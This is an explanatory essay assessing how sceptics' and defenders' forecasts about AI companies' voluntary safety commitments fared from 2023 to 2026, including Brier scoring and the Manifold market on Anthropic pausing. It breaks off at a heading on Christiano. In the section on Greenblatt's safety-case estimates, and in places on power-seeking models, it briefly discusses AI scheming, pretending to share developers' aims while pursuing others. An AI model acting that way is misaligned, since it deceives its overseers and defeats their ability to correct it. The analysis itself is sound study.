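# How pessimists' predictions about AI companies' safety commitments have fared, 2023 to 2026

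## What the companies promised, and how a forecast about a promise can be scored

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to let outsiders test their models before release, set aside computing power for safety research, and stop work on a model if its dangerous abilities outgrew their precautions. Nearly all of these were voluntary commitments, which no law obliged a company to make or keep. From early on, sceptics expected the companies to soften the wording once the promises became expensive to keep, sideline safety staff, and spend the computing power on products. Others, including some who had helped draft the promises, thought a well-designed one could last long enough to become the template for a law.

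By December 2026 there is enough of a record to check many of these expectations. This takes some care because the promises differ greatly in how demanding they were and in how easily an outsider could tell whether a company had kept them.

### The promises

The earliest promise at issue came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 5 July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to keep control of AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" ("compute" means computing power). The words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of it. OpenAI also promised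 the compute to the problem of alignment and called the new team only its chief bet on that problem, so it was unclear whether other teams' work would count toward the pledge. Within a year Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never allocated the compute to the team.

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the US government on eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. They would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They would also report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. Eight more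 companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so they arguably didn't apply to a new model that only matched a rival's.

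On 19 September 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it undertook to pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrew its safety measures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. These documents, called safety frameworks, have varied in strictness from the start. OpenAI's first version barred release of any model that still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and further development of any that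 rated above "high". Google wrote that it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", and left the choice of safeguard to be settled case by case.

Sixteen organisations, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, turned the idea into a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to name the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

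The newest pledges date from September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. His first step was for each company to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, who would check whether the company follows its stated practices. Anthropic would do this unilaterally, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press reported as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

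The companies' safety commitments have become less voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, a Californian law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The companies still write their own frameworks, but a company that ignores its framework in 2026 may be breaking a law as well as a promise. A forecaster writing in 2023 could not have counted on that.

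### How an if-then commitment works

The safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay its work if it needs time to add them. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, so he has a stake in it. Such commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the future can sign the same text. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect the safeguards then, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive can expect the company to have to do no more than run tests.

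The usual example is help with biological weapons, and the first version of the RSP is detailed enough to trace it step by step. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered by danger and each with matching safeguards, and placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with access to search engines and textbooks. A model that knew how to help but refused would still qualify, because anyone who stole it could probably remove the refusals for under 1% of the training cost.

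Nobody can test for this directly, because that would mean giving novices a laboratory and seeing whether they produce a weapon. Companies use easier substitutes, such as questions a working biologist could answer. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Anthropic committed to running such tests every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvement in methods. The company aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests at 99 units, gets no warning, and doesn't test again until 396, when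 the model is still about a third short of the danger point.

Once the alarm went off, Anthropic could not continue training until its security was good enough that criminal or terrorist hackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. It could not release the model until experts had spent at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get serious help from it and failed. If the security was not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the danger proved real, training would not resume until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

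Much of this rested on Anthropic's own judgement, since the company wrote the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It could decide that an alarm had been overcautious, write a new test, record the change and go on training. Anthropic later conceded part of the problem. According to Williams and Freund, one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in 2026 was that attaching a very severe consequence to a threshold gives a company a motive not to declare that it has crossed it. Most frameworks of this kind should also be checked for an escape clause, which lets the company set a commitment aside, usually because a competitor has not followed suit. The first RSP had a narrow escape clause for an "extreme emergency". The second version, in October 2024, widened it to cover cases where a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

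### Two kinds of pessimism

Pessimism about AI safety can mean two different things. Institutional pessimism is the view that companies will not keep costly safety promises under competitive pressure. Technical pessimism is the view that the problem of making very capable AI do what people intend is too hard for current methods to solve in time. Many people hold both views, which may be why the two get confused, but a person can hold either without the other.

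An engineer could agree with OpenAI's July 2023 claim that aligning superintelligence is a tractable machine learning problem, yet expect the company to spend the compute it promised for that work on its next product. She is an institutional pessimist and a technical optimist, and she fears that a solvable problem will go unsolved for lack of resources. Her colleague might trust OpenAI to provide all the compute but expect the team to make no progress with it. If OpenAI then withholds the compute, her forecast is correct, while his forecast about the research remains untested.

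Individual pessimists don't always fit neatly into one category. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubted that careful operation and moderate caution are enough to make AI safe, a mostly technical objection. He also granted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but said that at other times it does not. A single score for "the pessimists" would hide this mix of views.

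### Grading the promises

Five grades are enough to describe what can happen to a promise.

- *Kept*: the promise came due and the company did what it had said.
- *Kept in part*: the company did some of it, or did it late, or did it for only some of its models.
- *Weakened*: the company changed the text, and now owes less.
- *Broken*: the promise came due, the text still stood, and the company did not do it.
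- *Untested*: the condition has not arisen, or the deadline has not passed.

People mainly disagree about when weakening a promise counts as breaking it. Anthropic's policy allowed for revision from the start. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, and Anthropic had to record the change in the document before acting on it. The Seoul signatories also agreed to explain any change of approach publicly. A company that follows such a procedure to weaken its safety commitments still keeps its promise about how it would make changes. If it secretly departs from its policy without revising the text, it breaks both promises, and outsiders cannot object because they do not know.

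Many people reject this distinction. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word when it dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of the RSP, on 24 February 2026. These critics have a point. If a company may rewrite a promise the week before it becomes hard to keep, the promise restrained very little, and advance notice does not help the people who relied on it, some of whom perhaps took jobs because of it. A commenter under the online post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that the old text was clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that whether Anthropic might change the text was a separate question. Two grades keep those questions apart, but "weakened" is still not a mild verdict, since many of the pessimists predicted weakening.

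The same promise can be scored as both broken and weakened. In 2023 Anthropic promised tests every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed on its change log that the latest round had finished three days late, and in the same revision it lengthened the interval to six months. The delay was, strictly speaking, a breach, but a trivial one. The longer interval matters more, although Anthropic gave a fair reason for it, that rushed tests are worse tests.

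Grading a promise as broken also requires evidence that the company failed to keep it, and a company's silence is not such evidence. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions and answered each of them for sixteen companies, giving a zero wherever they found no adequate public documentation from the company itself. That is a reasonable way to measure disclosure. But eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and some of those may have excellent security that they choose not to describe. If a promise has come due and no outsider can check it, the scorer should leave it ungraded and say so.

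### Scoring the forecasts

An on-record forecast is a dated, public statement, made before the event and specific enough to turn out wrong. "The policy is empty" may be perceptive, but it can't be scored because it isn't specific enough. A critic could have kept saying it whatever Anthropic did next, dismissing a pause as a show or citing a rewrite as proof.

A forecast such as "There is a 90% chance that the company will change the policy before it binds" can be scored, usually with the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the company changes the policy in time, the forecaster gets (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it does not, the forecaster gets (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% to everything always gets 0.25. One miss at 90% adds as much to a forecaster's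 total as eighty-one hits at 90%.

A forecast needs precise wording as much as it needs a probability. Even if "binds" means May 2025, when Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, the score depends on what counts as a change. If any revision counts, version 2.0 made the forecast true in October 2024, seven months before the deadline, and the Brier score is 0.01. If only the loss of the pause commitment counts, the change came nine months too late and the score is 0.81. A scorer who chooses between these readings after seeing the outcome can choose the result, so the forecaster's own wording has to decide. Where that wording is ambiguous, the forecast should get both scores. Most pessimists gave no probability at all. Their forecasts can still come true or fail, but they have no Brier score, and nobody should invent one for them.

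The most obvious mistake in scoring forecasts is to count beliefs that people reported only after the event. Williams and Freund wrote, after Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment, that they had already thought it unlikely the company would ever pause. There is no reason to doubt them, but their statement cannot count as a forecast.

Quoting only some of a person's forecasts can mislead even when every quote is genuine. Suppose a critic makes ten forecasts at 90% and nine come true. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09, which is very good. If only the nine correct forecasts are quoted, it falls to 0.01, which is nearly perfect. A fair assessment counts every prediction a person made on the subject, and treats optimists the same way. Even then, the correct forecasts may not be independent. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so one rewrite by Anthropic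 can settle several forecasts at once, and five correct forecasts may reflect a single lucky guess.

The scoring date can also change the verdict. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, and a scorer of pause commitments who stopped that day would have found Anthropic's still in force, though it was gone fourteen months later. OpenAI's compute pledge ran for four years, so until July 2027 a defender can say the company still has time to meet it, whatever has happened to the team. A forecast with no deadline, such as "they will weaken it eventually", can come true on any day but never quite fail. Early December 2026 is also an arbitrary stopping point, late enough to judge most of the promises of 2023 and 2024 but much too early to judge the pledges of September 2026, which are about ten weeks old.

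## The forecast that the promises would not hold

The sceptics and the people who designed these policies both expected from the start that voluntary commitments would be insufficient. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, said so in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which came out a week after Anthropic's policy and argued for adopting such policies widely. They disagreed about whether the promises could hold until there was a law, and some of the sceptics said publicly beforehand that they would not.

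### Why they expected failure

The most basic reason was competition, and *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that a company without a huge lead can't use its money and time very differently from its rivals and still stay at the front. Such a company would delay only briefly for safety and put only a small or moderate share of its resources into it, even if its leaders cared about safety more than most. Greenblatt went further than many critics in thinking that a careful company would usually be right not to pause, because it could do more to reduce the danger from others with a powerful model than by dropping out. He expected the company's leaders to agree, since they would trust themselves at least as much as he did, and he expected the leaders of less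 careful companies to think the same about themselves.

A company can also rewrite its own promise. In a later comment, Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic's policy required a pause only until Anthropic changed the policy, and he suspected that many of its employees had not thought about this. Such a change doesn't require bad faith. By the time a model reaches a threshold written in 2023, the company will know much more, and some of what it has learned will be a good reason to change the policy. Competitive reasons will be hard to tell apart from the good ones, perhaps even for the people making the change.

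Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2023), gave the most detailed version of the complaint about vague thresholds in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* on 25 October 2023. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. Operators there have to state the highest acceptable probability of an accident and show that their plant stays below it. The American nuclear regulator, for example, wants a reactor design to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's first policy contained no such figure. It described some risks as "speculative" or "unlikely" without giving a probability. Campos argued that without one, nobody can show that a company has failed, and the company can keep changing the standard. He proposed that a panel of experts and forecasters publish estimates of risks such as the yearly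 chance that China or Russia would steal an ASL-3 model.

The last reason was that nobody outside a company could make it keep its word. At Anthropic the closest thing to an outside check was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Greenblatt had serious doubts about it. The Trust could choose three of the company's five directors but had chosen one. It had only three trustees left, none with technical expertise in AI. Anthropic's general counsel also seemed to have told a journalist that the board probably couldn't dismiss the chief executive if that would badly hurt shareholders. Greenblatt thought this was likely wrong in law, but he took it as a sign of how little the Trust would restrain the company in practice. He wrote that a company that wanted to bind itself could explain to its employees exactly when it would pause and ask them to hold it to that. None had, which he counted as some evidence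 about what they would do.

These reasons don't all lead to the same forecast. If thresholds are vague enough, a company never needs to rewrite its promise, because it can keep saying that its models haven't reached them. Rewriting only makes sense if the old text was starting to constrain the company, or if the company thought it soon would. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 therefore confirmed the fear about rewriting, but it was also some evidence against the idea that the thresholds were too loose to matter.

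### What they said, and when

In July 2023, the month OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, the technology executive Liron Shapira wrote an opinion piece in The Information headlined "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead". He described the pledge as 20% of the company's computing resources, though OpenAI had promised only 20% of the compute it had secured by then. The piece is an early and clear example of scepticism about OpenAI's plan, but it does not count as a forecast that the compute pledge would fail. Its headline is a recommendation, and someone could want OpenAI to pause and still expect it to provide all the compute it had promised.

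The arguments over Anthropic's policy in October 2023 came closer to forecasts, though many were about what the policy contained. A commenter named Akash complained that it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to start again. Another critic said a serious commitment would include details such as named tests, the score at which scaling would stop and the safeguards that would follow, but found mainly promises to work these out later. This critic conceded that nobody yet knew how to write such a document, and thought the companies should tell governments so.

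One commenter's warning from that month describes what happened later quite well. The commenter feared that safety advocates would put something in place that they hoped would lead to a pause, but that when it mattered the companies would read it differently and press ahead with the government's support. The commenter called it dangerously naive to assume this wouldn't happen. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had just defended the policies in a post describing them as "pauses done right", agreed that this was a serious concern and said he wanted public scrutiny of the policies partly to prevent it. The warning gave no date or probability. It also got one detail wrong, since Anthropic openly removed the pause commitment in 2026 rather than reinterpreting it.

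Pessimists also feared that governments would copy the policies into law. Companies could then keep scaling until somebody proved that a model was dangerous, whereas in other hazardous industries the company has to prove that its product is safe. California's SB 53 goes some way in that direction, since companies still write their own frameworks under it.

Campos made several claims in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that sound like forecasts, though he did not quantify any of them. He expected the whole approach to be "negative by default", meaning worse for safety than doing without it. That can't be tested, because nobody can observe the years since 2023 without RSPs. He also wrote that the policies contained "a white knight clause that kills commitments", referring to the escape clause. This claim has held up well. The clause was wider in the next version,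 and making commitments conditional on what rivals do was central to the case for dropping the pause commitment. He further objected that advocates were promoting a framework that would get stronger over time, when nobody had shown this happening anywhere within a few years.

On 23 January 2025, Greenblatt estimated a below 20% chance that companies would succeed in making a high-assurance safety case if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms the best human experts across practically all intellectual work. Such a case is a structured argument, open to audit, that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Greenblatt suggested limiting that risk to 0.25% over the company's whole lifetime. He also thought that no company was likely to hold back on its own merely because it couldn't make the case.

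The first half of this is mostly technical pessimism. A company would need security good enough to stop the most determined spying by the most capable states. Greenblatt thought this could not be done in four years without crippling the company's work. The company would also have to rule out scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. He thought there was roughly a 15% chance that the evidence would look very favourable. Even then he would put the probability of scheming at about 3%, and lowering that to 0.25% would take further evidence favouring safety by about 13 to 1.

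He considered the obvious reply, that earlier AI systems could do much of the safety research. On optimistic assumptions, one year with AI that triples the pace of research and another with AI that multiplies it by ten would add eleven years of work. He halved this to allow for delays and difficulties, leaving about six. Roughly five of those would come from the second, faster AI, which might be scheming, so a company would need a safety case for it before trusting its research.

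Greenblatt also thought companies probably wouldn't pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% annual risk of existential catastrophe. He expected some to stop if their leaders believed the risk was above 50%. This forecast is untested as of December 2026. It covers the four years to January 2029 and concerns a pause of many years, so the shorter pauses of 2026 don't settle it. In a follow-up comment, written before xAI and Meta had published safety policies, he said he didn't expect Anthropic to pause and wait for sufficient safeguards, or OpenAI to keep "the spirit" of its Preparedness Framework if powerful AI came soon. The prediction about Anthropic looks right after version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Whether the one about OpenAI holds will depend on who decides what the spirit of the framework was.

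The last of these forecasts came on 29 November 2025, when Mikhail Samin published a post titled *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. Less than three months later, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The title is a judgement about trust and doesn't mention a particular promise, but it is public and dated, and outsiders could observe whether its condition, a change in governance, was met. The forecast was also easier to make than it would have been in 2023, because Anthropic had already loosened its policy once.

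### A market on whether Anthropic would pause

The best-documented forecast of the period grew out of Akash's complaint. Hubinger replied sharply that Akash could not have read the policy, and quoted its bolded commitment to pause scaling and/or delay deployment whenever Anthropic couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Another reader pointed out that, because of the "and/or", Anthropic could in principle delay a release and keep training. Hubinger answered that the document set separate conditions for training and release elsewhere.

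Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, thought Akash was largely right. He said the conditions for continuing to train were a list of security measures that Anthropic could carry out whenever it liked. The measures would cost money, but he saw no realistic case in which Anthropic would want to continue and be unable to, which is what he took a pause to mean. He added that OpenAI had promised to spend compute on alignment research while it trained its next model, and that nobody would call that a commitment to a conditional pause.

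Hubinger conceded that the policy didn't yet specify anything besides security that would stop training, and that it was a relatively weak commitment to pause scaling. But the security had to be in place before Anthropic had an ASL-3 model, so if the models improved faster than the security did, the company would have to wait. He thought there was "a reasonable chance" of this. He didn't know whether Anthropic would tell the public about an internal pause, and suggested a prediction market. Habryka opened one on Manifold, a site where people bet play money.

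Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them* was a market on whether those commitments would make Anthropic delay scaling or developing more powerful systems for at least one month. Habryka and Hubinger would decide together. If they disagreed, Habryka would go down a list of five other people, starting with the researcher Buck Shlegeris and including Karnofsky, until someone was willing to rule. The market would resolve when Anthropic reached ASL-4, as Hubinger suggested, or earlier if neither judge thought the answer could still change, for example because RSPs had died out.

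A trader asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments. Habryka, who had bet on No, said that a strictly stronger replacement would still count towards Yes, because it would contain the original. If the changes were mixed, he would resolve the market as No, since the original commitments would have turned out not to matter.

This rule is relevant to a dispute the two men had in 2026, after version 3.0. Hubinger maintained that in 2023 he had only been defending the clarity of the text, and had said nothing about whether Anthropic might change it. Habryka replied, under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the real condition had always been whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. The first part of the 2023 exchange did concern the text, as Hubinger says, but his "reasonable chance" was a forecast of what the company would do. The market he helped design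 made no exception for a rewrite of the policy.

The Manifold market stood at 35% soon after it opened, and one of the critics wrote that this made him take the security commitments a little more seriously. The price was 21% in February 2025 and 11% by mid-October, five months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The market's state since then is unconfirmed. By Habryka's rule, it should resolve No after version 3.0, unless the judges know of an earlier pause that Anthropic kept quiet. If it resolves No, the Brier scores for the three prices would be about 0.12, 0.04 and 0.01, all better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. Hubinger's own forecast can't be scored, because "a reasonable chance" could mean 10% or 40%.

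A No would not prove that the pessimists were right about companies. One defender of the policies pointed out in 2023 that a company that gets its security ready in time has no need to pause, which is how the policy was supposed to work. A company that relaxed the standard would also have no need to pause. The market settles whether Hubinger's expectation came true, but its outcome is little evidence of which of these happened. One trader saw that a Yes could mislead too, since Anthropic might stop for a month or two, make some token improvement and carry on. That trader put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems at about 5%, the most exact sceptical forecast in the discussion.

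### Where the forecasts missed

Few of the pessimists' forecasts have plainly failed, partly because the pessimists were right about a lot and partly because most of their forecasts had no deadline.

The clearest miss is about thresholds. Anyone who took the complaint about vagueness to mean that a company would never admit to reaching a threshold would have been wrong within two years. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* was about whether any language model released by the end of 2025 would meet Anthropic's definition of ASL-3. It resolved Yes on 23 May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

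Even so, the resolution makes the thresholds look slightly better than they were. Anthropic later explained that it had put safeguards in place as a precaution, while it was still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Campos was right that it would be hard to tell when a model had crossed the threshold, but the company added safeguards despite that uncertainty, which his argument gave no particular reason to expect.

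In 2026 a commenter asked whether anyone had said beforehand that the criteria were too ambiguous, and whether anyone had suggested better ones or foreseen that Anthropic would lose the ability to rule out danger long before it could confirm it. Campos had made the first point in a post of October 2023. The commenter knew of nobody who had done either of the others, and concluded that good criteria had been very hard to write. Another participant replied that it was not his job to write criteria for building a technology that might end the world. That is a reasonable moral position, but it doesn't show how much the critics foresaw.

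One part of Greenblatt's description of the industry is out of date. In January 2025 he wrote that few companies had officially said it might ever be good to slow down for safety, and that basically none showed much public interest in coordinating with others. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for that. This is a small error, because Greenblatt had allowed that attitudes might shift as AI became more obviously capable, and a call to slow down is still only a promise.

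Defenders of the policies also made predictions that proved wrong. According to Habryka, Anthropic employees repeatedly told him that the company was on track for security that could withstand state-backed hackers, and would pause if it fell short. Hubinger wrote in 2023 that his hopes for RSPs depended on governments turning them into regulation. In 2026 he called that outcome extremely unlikely and said people should therefore think less of that route.

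### "Right to call it empty"

After version 3.0, people had very different memories of what had been foreseeable. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said it had been "completely obvious from day one" that incentives would force Anthropic to abandon such commitments. Another doubted that most people would have predicted it. Karnofsky said that, if asked at the time, he would have expected the policies to change almost beyond recognition, as other new projects of his had. One participant told Habryka that his view of RSPs had "aged better than mine" and promised to write about why. This last account is the easiest to believe because it is the only one that admits an error.

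Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and probably the best-known technical pessimist, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever trusted the policy at all. He asked readers to update their beliefs and stop being surprised each time they found that he had been "right to call it empty".

A commenter then searched, by hand and with AI tools, for a place where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. The search included *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. It has a passage about executives who convince themselves that they must be the first to build more powerful AI, but the passage is about companies in general and doesn't mention the policy. In one post, Yudkowsky had given Anthropic some credit as possibly the only company willing to keep testing an AI as it grew more capable. MIRI had published criticism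 of RSPs and the tests they rely on, arguing that they could not establish safety. The commenter objected that a policy can be insufficient without being empty, just as one person's vegan diet does little to end animal suffering but is still a real diet.

Habryka answered that Yudkowsky had made predictions of this kind quite clearly in a long conversation with Anthropic staff at LessOnline, a 2024 gathering. More than thirty people were in the room, he said, and several could probably confirm it. He thought it odd to treat that as no evidence just because nobody had put it online.

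The commenter distinguished Yudkowsky's claim that he never trusted the policy from his request that people trust his judgement more in future. Politeness is reason enough to believe the first, since most beliefs are never written down, but the second needs better support. People who were in the room have reason to trust his judgement more, but everyone else has only one friendly witness, speaking two years later, with no exact wording and no list of the other predictions Yudkowsky made that day. The commenter offered to be persuaded if others came forward. The two ended close to agreement, as Habryka accepted that his own testimony was not much evidence, while two or three independent accounts would be quite a lot.

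Yudkowsky probably said something like this in 2024, since Habryka's account is specific and fits well with everything else Yudkowsky has written. But it wasn't an on-record forecast, because he didn't say it publicly and nobody has produced the wording. The wording matters more than the number of witnesses. If he said that Anthropic would drop the commitment to pause, he made a good forecast. If he said only that the policy was empty, the 2026 rewrite is awkward for him as well as for Anthropic, since a company has little reason to remove an empty clause.

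Habryka's record has a similar gap. He wrote in 2026 that he had consistently told people, online and at events, to assume that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them, and he named Greenblatt as someone who could confirm it. He thought that no company in this position could secure itself against state-backed hackers, so Anthropic would have to change the promise or wreck itself. He did not expect the cause to be competition or bad faith, the usual explanations. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him calling the old policy "obviously unworkable" and saying that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though it should still answer for breaking its word. In October 2023 he had argued that the ASL-3 measures were so achievable that they would never cause a pause. The two claims can both be true because they mostly concern different levels, but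 remembering him only as a sceptic misses that he expected one promise to be too easy and the next to be impossible.

Mowshowitz's scepticism is easier to check because, as the commenter who had challenged Yudkowsky noted, he had bet on No in Habryka's market. The commenter also said that the date on Samin's post gave him very good standing to say "I told you so".

Yudkowsky had also told readers to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, and not to call it refuted when a company makes a promise it has yet to honour or when there is some arguable sign of hope. This is partly sound, because a company that announces a commitment has not yet kept it. Anyone who judged the pessimists wrong in September 2023 because Anthropic had published a policy would have done so far too early.

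Yudkowsky's rule sets no date for judging the outcome. A broken promise counts as evidence for it at once, but a cynic can always say that a promise kept for three years could still be broken in the fourth. OpenAI's compute pledge at least had a four-year term, and Habryka's market was tied to ASL-4. Yudkowsky would have needed something similar, such as a statement in 2024 that Anthropic would drop its pause commitment before the end of 2026.

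## The case for conditional promises

The people who promoted safety frameworks also made predictions, and the rules for scoring the sceptics' predictions apply to theirs too. Three of them, Evan Hubinger, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, set out their reasoning in autumn 2023, when Anthropic's policy was weeks old. All three wanted governments to take over from the companies eventually.

### A pause with a written end

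In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Hubinger, posting as evhub (2023), responded to such calls on 14 October in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He welcomed the pressure but thought the campaigners weren't asking for any particular policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of what would end it, and proposed writing that condition into the companies' policies in advance. People who wanted a permanent stop could ask for conditions that nobody would be able to meet.

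He expected companies and governments to accept this much more readily than an immediate halt, because a halt would cost them money now, while a conditional promise would cost them something only if a future model turned out to be dangerous. He also thought political influence grows with use, so a modest policy in 2023 would make a strict one easier to get later, just as American presidents who get one bill through Congress find the next one easier. A critic who expects only one opening for legislation would conclude instead that a weak policy might use it up.

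Hubinger also described how things could go well from there. Companies would promise to stop at certain test results. Early tests would only need to show that a model couldn't do catastrophic harm even if it tried, which he believed researchers could measure reliably with enough careful engineering. A model able to seize power would need a test of whether it would try, and nobody knew how to build one. He wanted the policies to leave that test openly unspecified. Governments would turn the policies into law, and researchers would specify the test once they understood the inner workings of models well enough. Until then, the law would restrict the companies and push them to spend on that research instead of bigger models.

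Several commenters objected to *RSPs are pauses done right*. One wanted work to resume only when scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build very capable AI without a large risk of extinction, and pointed out that nobody could yet turn this into a benchmark. This is a good answer to the charge that pause campaigners were vague, since Hubinger's own plan lacked the same benchmark. His plan did at least cover the years before the benchmark would be needed. But a company that sets the benchmark itself, under competitive pressure, can choose one it already meets, so the plan only works if the law is in place before dangerous models are built.

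### Agreement between people who disagree

Karnofsky was more worried than his proposal might suggest. In late 2023 he wrote that if companies developed very powerful AI soon on their current course, the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend), or something about as bad, was between 10% and 90%. He said that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development and stop expanding production of the most advanced chips. He was less sure about the partial pause that campaigners might actually get, such as a ban in a few countries or a ban on large training runs alone, because researchers might move elsewhere or progress might later resume much faster. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

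Karnofsky therefore looked for terms that people with much lower estimates could accept. In 2024 he gave the example of a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If an AI model's advice would give that person more than, say, a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the company must ensure that no determined user can get such advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the model. People who accept this condition can still argue for others. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to get people to agree that anyone should prepare for a pause at all. The idea found support outside the companies. According to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who recommended if-then commitments in the journal Science in 2024.

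Karnofsky also saw the promises as drafts for regulation. He expected many of the first tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two, and thought voluntary policies might be the fastest way to find that out. Amodei likewise called RSPs a prototype for regulation in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He hoped governments would build a system of testing and auditing from the best parts of each company's policy.

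Critics feared that governments would treat the drafts as finished. METR responded by editing its post on 26 October 2023 to make clear that it didn't see RSPs as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky answered that where politicians strongly support strict rules, they will treat whatever the industry accepts as a minimum, and where they don't, an industry standard that includes conditional pauses is much better than nothing. This is mostly convincing, but he doesn't address the case in which a respectable company policy persuades undecided legislators that they can wait.

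### Christiano's qualified support

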